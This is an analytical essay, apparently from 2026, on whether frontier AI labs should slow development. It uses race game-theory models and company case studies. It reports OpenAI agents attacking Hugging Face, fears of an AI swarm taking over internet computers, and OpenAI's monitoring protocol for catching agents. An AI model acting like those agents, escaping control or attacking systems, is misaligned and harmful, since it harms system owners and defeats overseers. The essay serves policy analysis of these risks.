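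**Misuse.** Attackers can use any available model, so the danger depends on the most capable model whose safeguards are weak or removable, whoever built it. When the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could be broken for less than $300, the strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 protected only against misuse that required capabilities the other two lacked. Slowing the leading developers reduces this danger because it limits how capable open-weight models become, as in the worked model.

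The drawback is that defenders might lose their head start. At present they can use closed models to find and fix flaws for some months before attackers get an open-weight equivalent, as they did with Mythos Preview. If an open-weight developer led the field, attackers and defenders would get each new ability on the same day. However, a company in the lead might stop publishing its models' weights. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have started to keep their best models to themselves. Moonshot says it aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability, so if it took the lead, it would have to hold back models that did so or weaken them before release. The reply is therefore weakest on misuse.

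**Loss of control** is the worry that an AI pursues goals its developers never intended and that they can't stop it. The Hugging Face agents did little lasting damage, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm with the same tendencies and greater ability could take over computers across the whole internet. The third premise matters most for this danger. If the first system to pose it can do irreversible harm, a great deal depends on how carefully its developer built and tested that system.

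But if slowing does put a follower in front, that follower reaches the dangerous level later than the leader would have. Suppose the level is 24 points in the worked model. At full speed the leader gets there in one year. If it stops, a follower with *a* = 12 gets there in about two and a half. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the leader would have a 20 percent chance of losing control at this level, and the follower a 30 percent chance if it arrived on the same date. Stopping then reduces the danger if the extra year and a half lowers the follower's risk by more than a third. Amodei believes that another year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He is thinking of careful developers, though, and a follower would benefit only if it could get the results of that work and chose to use them.

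The leaders also may not be much safer than the developers behind them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded companies on their plans to keep control of very powerful AI, and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. They judged even the industry's more constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". If none of the companies could control such a system, replacing one leader with another would change little, and the delay would be worth having whoever ended up in front.

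**Authoritarian advantage.** A Chinese model with excellent safeguards would not reassure someone who fears what the Chinese government would do with it. This fear depends on how far one state's AI is ahead of another's, and hardly at all on how careful the companies are. The reply therefore doesn't need its third premise in its usual form, and it is strongest against a slowdown by all US developers. Even if the US leaders only halved their speed in the worked model, their lead over a follower with *a* = 12 would shrink from four months to less than two within a year, though the follower would not overtake them.

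How much harm this would do depends on how the models are used. Anthropic warns that AI could end authoritarian governments' dependence on human enforcers. But a government can watch and repress its own people with models that are several months old, so a US lead of that size does little to prevent it. The size of the lead matters more for military power, because Anthropic expects states to be able to field some new abilities within weeks. Yet Anthropic also describes the contest as having no finish line, and says a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. If so, losing two months of the lead would matter much less than falling behind for years.

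Other countries may not regard an American lead as safe either. According to the safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. Fear of China is also no reason for one US company to keep racing if another would stay ahead of China without it.

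## How the size of a lead affects caution

A developer's position in the race may affect how careful it is. Anthropic, for example, might be less careful with OpenAI a week behind than with a year's lead, and comparing companies' safety records doesn't account for this. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used this idea to argue that the US should race. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumed the US government would care enough about safety.

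Since at least 2013, game theorists have studied whether a bigger lead makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. Their models also show how a lead might affect the developers who are behind.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

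A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures hostility, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. How safe it is depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

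This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing only its own choice. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would then be its payoff. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore does better by cutting its safety only when *s* is greater than Δ / *e*, so Δ / *e* is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to cut its own.

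With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That is better for the second team than letting the leader win, which would give it 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. When the leader stays at 0.5, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to lower its safety level that far.

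If the leader slows its capability research and its lead shrinks to 0.15, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. With a lead of 0.6, it could have been completely safe. This is the best theoretical support for the reply.

The model also gives a reason to believe the third premise even if the companies don't differ in character. All the teams in the model have the same values, yet a follower that overtakes the leader and leads by 0.15 is less careful than the old leader was with a lead of 0.3. It would become just as careful if its lead grew to 0.3.

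The fourth premise, that leaders use their lead for safety, is built into the model. A team gains nothing by finishing early or winning by a wide margin, so the leader puts as much into safety as it can without losing. With a lead of 0.3, it puts in 0.5, more than its lead, because the second team is also afraid of a disaster. Real companies can use a lead for other things, such as earning revenue, or try to keep it.

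### Hostility, the number of teams and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random values between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* makes the race safer because skill then matters much more than risk-taking. When *µ* is close to zero, a team can gain an edge only by skimping on safety, so nobody takes any precautions.

The table shows the chance of disaster for *µ* = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

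| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility always increases the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually increases it too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

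More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams don't even know their own capability. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to decide how careful to be based on the average case. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* refines this result. It finds that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. Public rankings such as Artificial Analysis's give AI companies nearly full information about each other's capabilities, and in the autumn of 2026 they showed the leaders almost level.

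*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer economic model with similar results about the number of firms. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once one of them reaches AGI. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

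Hostility between states may be close to the top of the scale. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of *e* above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

### The nearest rival

The formula uses the leader's lead over the team in second place. While OpenAI is one point behind Anthropic, Anthropic's lead over Moonshot therefore does little to let it be cautious without losing first place.

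This can reverse the argument for racing, because the leader may lower the risk of disaster by dropping out. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and hostility is again 0.6. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.17 and the chance of disaster is 83 percent. If it leaves the race, the second team leads by 0.4, its safety level is 0.67, and the chance of disaster falls to 33 percent. The team that left is also better off, with a payoff of 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.27, compared with 0.17 if it had stayed and won.

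However, the team that left would be tempted to come back. Once the new leader had settled on a safety level of 0.67, the old leader could return and win with a level of almost 0.77. A new leader that expected this would be less careful from the start. Withdrawing therefore helps only if the other teams believe it is permanent, and a company that merely announces a pause may not convince them.

If all the US leaders slowed and Moonshot took the lead, its caution would depend on how far ahead it was of its nearest rival. That rival might be DeepSeek, Z.ai or one of the American companies it had just passed. A narrow lead would leave Moonshot little time to spend on safety.

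### When a follower cuts corners

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, the second team never causes a disaster because it never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lets a follower gamble before the leader has finished.

Two states move up through three levels of knowledge, and each has the same fixed chance of moving up in every period. A state can also choose each period to wait or to deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win and to cause a disaster. A weaker version that it understands better is safer, and a state that reaches the third level can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing the race gives a payoff of −*e*, where *e* is less than 1, and winning gives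 a payoff of 0.

Stafford and colleagues compare a race in which one state is a level behind with a race in which the two are tied. They look for the safest equilibrium in each case, so a real race could be less safe. Under the conditions they set out, which race is safer depends on hostility multiplied by how well the follower's weaker technology works.

- *Low:* both states can wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.
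- *Intermediate:* a follower waits while it is behind, but both states deploy a cautious version once they are level. A tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- *High:* a follower gambles on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

The most dangerous follower is hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning, because a follower with no chance gives up. The leader may respond to a reckless follower by deploying sooner, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

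China's leading developers are only a few months behind, so they appear to have a chance of catching up. But nobody can convert a lag in months into the paper's levels of knowledge, so it is unclear whether the most dangerous case applies. If it does, either a much larger American lead or a much smaller one could make the followers more careful.

The ratchet objection makes the larger lead harder to rely on, because followers that inherit the leader's advances stay capable and may never fall far enough behind to give up. Stafford and colleagues warn that if states can no longer keep technical secrets, followers that had no chance of winning may gain one, "potentially increasing risk dramatically". They suggest that reducing hostility may work better than having other countries try to widen or narrow the gap, which they don't recommend. In their model, lower hostility never makes the race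 more dangerous.

They also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with hostility at 0.3, each use of a state's most powerful technology carries some risk of disaster. When this risk is above about 20 percent, both states hold back while one is behind. Between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a cautious version and the follower still waits. Below 17 percent, both use the most powerful version they have. Lowering the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall risk.

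A careful leader that publishes its safety methods, as Anthropic does under its Race to the Top strategy, may not always help. A small improvement in safety might only persuade a follower to deploy a technology it would otherwise have held back. This problem is smaller when hostility between the states is high, because they are more likely to be deploying their most powerful technology already, and any improvement then makes it safer.

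### When careful developers survive

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies whether careful developers can survive when everyone tends to copy whoever earns most. Developers race in pairs over a fixed number of steps. Skipping precautions saves money and makes a developer *v* times as fast, but a developer that always skips them has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. A developer can take precautions at every step, never take them, or start by taking them and then copy its rival's last move.

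When the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way, two thresholds matter. The developers are better off as a group if all of them are careful when

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Two careless developers finish *v* times as fast, so they earn *v* times as much per round, but they keep their earnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Careful behaviour spreads through the population only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

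The 3 comes from how developers share the prize. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one, for a total of 3/2. A careful developer wins half against another careful one and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 1/2, which is a third as much.

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are setback risks of 33 and 78 percent. Between those thresholds, carelessness spreads even though all the developers would be better off if everyone were careful. Even if skipping precautions made a developer only slightly faster, careful behaviour would spread only if the setback risk were above about 67 percent, because any speed advantage wins the whole prize. More teams make this worse, since a single careless team can beat all the careful ones.

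These thresholds count only the developers' own earnings. If a setback also harmed the public, society would want precautions at lower levels of risk.

Nobody in this model has a head start, but a careful leader with a large enough one could beat a careless rival. Against a rival moving 1.5 times as fast, the leader would need to start a third of the way along the course. If carelessness made the rival only 10 percent faster, the leader would need a head start of about 9 percent of the course. A careful leader therefore needs a large lead only if its precautions slow it down a lot.

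The results are more hopeful in longer races, where the income from each step matters more than the final prize. Careful developers do well in these races, and the main problem is too much caution when the risk is low. Anthropic describes the AI contest as having no finish line, which is closer to this case than to a sprint to a single decisive system.

Caution also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks where a few developers have far more connections than the rest. Carelessness was much less common than when everyone competed equally with everyone else. AI development also has a few companies that many others watch and copy, so influencing those few might be enough to change how the others behave.

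### The 2026 race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race, and could see each other's previous move, progress and risk.

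In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned a small amount:

| Choices | Earnings for the round |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 for Safe, 2.4 for Unsafe |
| Both Unsafe | 2 each |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or tied players got 50 each. A player who won or tied could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

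The next table compares what participants chose from the second round onwards with what a pair could expect to earn by always making the same choice. The earnings are calculated from the rules for a nine-round race, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected earnings each, always Safe | Expected earnings each, always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
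| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when a pair that always chose it could expect to earn very little. Some of these choices made sense, because even in the 90 percent group, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds carried only a 10 percent risk and could win the whole prize.

The researchers' two preregistered hypotheses both failed. Participants were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent, and those who took more risk in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their main findings are exploratory.

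The strongest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when each player's first move was left out. Players who had just chosen Unsafe chose it again slightly more often when they were ahead. In the simpler analyses, which don't separate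 these cases, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment also differs from AI development in who bears the risk. A setback could hurt only the winner, whereas real companies can harm one another and the public. Their managers also have far more at stake than a few pounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals than that a large lead makes followers reckless.

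### What a lead does to each side

The models support both the reply and the objection, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful but may also push followers to take fewer precautions. A leader that slows alone may therefore be less able to take precautions itself, while a leader that pulls ahead may make its followers less careful.

The leader's caution matters more than the followers' for preventing loss of control, so Armstrong and colleagues' result supports the reply on that risk. But the followers' caution matters for preventing misuse even when they are behind, so making them reckless is a reason against racing.

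The effect of slowing also depends on what the leader does with the time. A leader that delays a model for more testing trades some of its lead for safety, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it can do so up to Δ / *e* without losing first place. A leader that simply does less research gives up some of its lead without gaining any safety. The model therefore gives a reason against cutting research, but it gives a reason against delaying for more testing only when the delay exceeds that limit.

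Followers may respond to the leader's behaviour as well as its position. If companies react as the participants did, a leader that visibly cuts corners gives its rivals a reason to do the same, and a visibly careful one may encourage caution. That would support the idea behind the Race to the Top, though it doesn't show that a company has to be in the lead to have this effect.

### Followers who learn from the leader

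None of these race models includes the copying that keeps real followers close to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability at the start. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower's chance of reaching the next level is the same whether the leader is one level ahead or two. In Han and colleagues' game and in the experiment, players move forward only through their own choices. So in all of these models, the follower keeps its full speed when the leader slows.

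The models therefore exaggerate how much of its lead a slowing leader loses. In the two-team example, a leader that gave up 0.15 of its capability saw its lead fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and its safety level from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose instead that the follower loses half as much capability as the leader, because it has less to copy. This is roughly what happens in the worked model of catching up when the leader halves its speed and the follower could sustain that speed alone. The lead then falls only to 0.225 and the safety level to 0.375. The chance of disaster is about 63 percent instead of 75, which is still higher than if the leader had not slowed.

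Copying would also reduce what a leader gains by racing, since the follower would soon get part of every advance. *The IAEA Solution*, also from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers followers who learn from the leader, but only through deals in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. With distillation, a follower gets much of the leader's knowledge without promising anything, so the leader has less to offer in a deal.

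The models in which capability or speed is fixed also leave out a benefit of delay. In them, a team can make its AI safer by going slower, but researchers never discover how to reach the same level of safety with less slowdown. But Stafford and colleagues let states learn how to use a technology more safely, and in their model waiting can remove the danger altogether. If a year of alignment research reduced the slowdown needed for every level of safety, a leader with a smaller lead might still be able to make its AI safer than before.

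Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same values, so it is a poor guide to a race between Anthropic and xAI. A careless company with a large lead might use none of it to work on safety. A careful company with a small lead might accept a greater chance of losing than the model predicts, especially if it trusted its rival to be careful too.

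## Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

In the race models, a leader automatically uses as much of its lead for safety as it can without losing. Real companies can also use a lead to earn money or to get further ahead. The reply's fourth premise is that the present leaders use theirs for safety. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What counts as spending the lead

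A company can spend its lead by delaying a model's training, internal use or release, or by moving staff, computing power or money from capability research to safety. Publishing safety methods can also reduce a company's lead, because competitors can use them without paying to develop them.

A lot of safety work doesn't reduce a developer's lead. Customers want models that follow instructions, so research into making them do this can pay for itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant this partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Security against theft can also protect a lead by keeping rivals from getting the model's weights.

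Precautions that someone else imposes don't show that a company is willing to pay for safety. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June cost Anthropic 18 days of sales, but Anthropic objected to it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and shorter tests

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Few AI companies have made a safety promise so easy to measure, although the amount would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

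The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

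In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to run safety checks that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, while some testers of the later o3 model had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The tests may be more efficient, but automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

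The shorter tests fit the idea that a developer with a smaller lead has less room to be cautious. OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors when it tested GPT-4, but by 2025 several were close behind. The broken pledge is harder to explain by a small lead. GPT-4 was the strongest public model for most of the Superalignment team's existence, so OpenAI had a lead but, according to Fortune's sources, did not use it for safety work as promised.

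### OpenAI's halt to training in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Axios reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes which work the company paused. OpenAI first shut down research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and restarted each one once it was secure. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well, on the models it was preparing for release. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement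 learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Its safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI does seem to have kept a promise it made in advance, or at least it chose to apply it when it could have argued that the evidence was unclear.

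On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and cutting off the models' internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the largest run had been on hold since before the August announcement, OpenAI had delayed it by more than nine weeks.

OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The clearest continuing burden is monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect the models' internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the agents' actions and reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

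This 20 percent measures something different from the 2023 pledge, which promised alignment research a share of all the computing power OpenAI had at the time. The new figure is the overhead for monitoring certain runs, and it could be a small part of OpenAI's total. Even if the same overhead applied to everything the company did, OpenAI would get about a sixth less work out of its chips. Suppose its progress also fell by a sixth, from 24 points a year to 20. In the worked model, its lead over a follower with *a* = 12 would settle at just over three months instead of four.

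OpenAI does not seem to have lost its place among the leading developers because of the halt. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by late October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second in Artificial Analysis's ranking in November. The full effect may appear later, because the training that OpenAI postponed in August would have gone into later models.

OpenAI did spend some of its lead on safety, but only after losing control of its own agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would require a sacrifice, but one worth making to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. A company that cares about that confidence has a commercial reason to slow down after a public failure, but less of a reason when nobody outside the company knows about the danger.

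### Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delay in training

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had changed course. In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei announced several voluntary measures, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists in detail:

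- Once it has trained a model that sets a new frontier, Anthropic will keep it out of capability research for 14 days. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately.
- Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, including some of the most senior. Dozens had already moved.
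- Anthropic won't release new frontier models to the general public until it has improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. He said that no particular incident prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants the time to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights from theft.

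The table compares the delays at both companies with a four-month lead, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap to the best open-weight models. The percentages are upper limits because each measure stopped only part of the company's work.

| Measure | Length | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning on models for release | 2 weeks | 11% |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run | more than 9 weeks, if unbroken | about half |
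| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in capability research | 14 days for each model | 11% |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | at least 6 weeks | about a third |

If the true gap is eight months, these shares are half as large. They don't mean Anthropic will lose a third of its lead for good. In the worked model, even if all its research stopped for six weeks, its lead over a follower with *a* = 12 would fall from 8 points to 5.5 and then recover once research resumed at its old pace.

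The six-week delay is long compared with Anthropic's lead over its nearest closed rival. First place in Artificial Analysis's ranking changed hands twice between 27 October and 17 November. Amodei called six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could well put Anthropic behind OpenAI or Google for part of 2027 if those companies keep to their schedules. It is the strongest public evidence for the fourth premise, because Anthropic is risking its place and no recent accident explains the delay.

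The six-week delay may hurt Anthropic less commercially than technically. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious threat to the business.

The staff moves could matter more than the delay. A hundred people do about 11 person-years of work in six weeks. If they stay in their new jobs, they will do that much again every six weeks, and the capability teams will have to work without them. It isn't clear what share of Anthropic's technical staff they make up, or whether the company will hire replacements.

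These measures also came when the leaders were almost level. The race models predict little caution in such a close contest, and much more in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead. The main changes in 2026 were the evidence of danger and the pressure from staff, governments and the public. A large lead may allow a company to be careful, but it doesn't seem to be why these companies slowed down.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

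Three and a half weeks before Amodei announced the delay, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

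Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because the data understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The tasks also have clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

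METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Anthropic's six-week delay, about 12 percent of a year, cancels only part of what the company has gained in speed. If Anthropic made no progress for those six weeks and then continued at 1.9 times its old pace, it would average about 1.7 times the old pace over the year. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, it would average about 1.2. Amodei himself wrote in his September essay that progress would still seem fast.

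They also give a rough upper limit on how much progress Anthropic would lose in the 14-day wait. Suppose Anthropic moves twice as fast as it used to and AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of the gain. If it had to go back to the assistance it had in 2024 and 2025, it would still move 1.2 times as fast as it did then, which is 60 percent of its present speed. Over fourteen days, it would lose between five and six days of progress. The actual loss is lower, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model, which is much better than anything it had in those years.

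The wait may still be useful for testing. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for only 24 hours before using it internally, and the new rule gives safety researchers two weeks with a model before it helps build the next one. Two weeks would not have been enough to find the abilities that took GPT-4's testers two months to discover. Amodei himself proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who accepts the ratchet objection should see some merit in that, since research secrets that stay inside Anthropic can't help the developers behind it. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's summary.

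Anthropic's public report was less complete than the private version. In August, the public report said that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

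### Do other companies copy the leader's precautions?

Publishing safety methods helps only if others use them. Amodei's evidence that they do comes mainly from hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

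Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likes this but sees a possible flaw. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he points out that job candidates want to show they fit in at Anthropic, so they may exaggerate how much they care about its practices. Other companies would then get a false idea of what attracts staff. He still expects the effects to be good overall.

Outside evaluators are a more recent example. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting them work inside the company, and it has since begun doing so. The White House announced an accord that recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That is quick progress for a voluntary practice, although the recommendation isn't evidence that other companies have followed it. Letting evaluators in also barely slows a company unless they can stop its work.

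### What the critics say

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gives no figures, but some cases support the claim, such as the first Claude, which Anthropic kept private in 2022, and the Pentagon contract it gave up. Restricting Mythos Preview probably cost it revenue as well.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed. Sometimes it does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes it has less choice than it appears to. He objects mainly to its strategy of racing to build powerful AI in order to set an example, which encourages others both to race and to be more careful. If Anthropic's own standards are far too low, as he believes, the extra care doesn't make up for the extra speed.

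The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In response to the first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 when he should stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

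Häggström notes that he is being generous in assuming Anthropic makes no progress during each wait. Based on the estimate from METR's figures, six waits would delay the dangerous model by about a month at most. But his calculation leaves out the delay in pretraining and the staff moves, which are likely to slow Anthropic more than the wait does. It also leaves out whatever safety researchers learn during the waits.

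Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and tell the world why, whatever OpenAI does. He considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. The reply's defenders could accept this principle and still doubt that stopping would delay anything, which is a dispute about the first premise.

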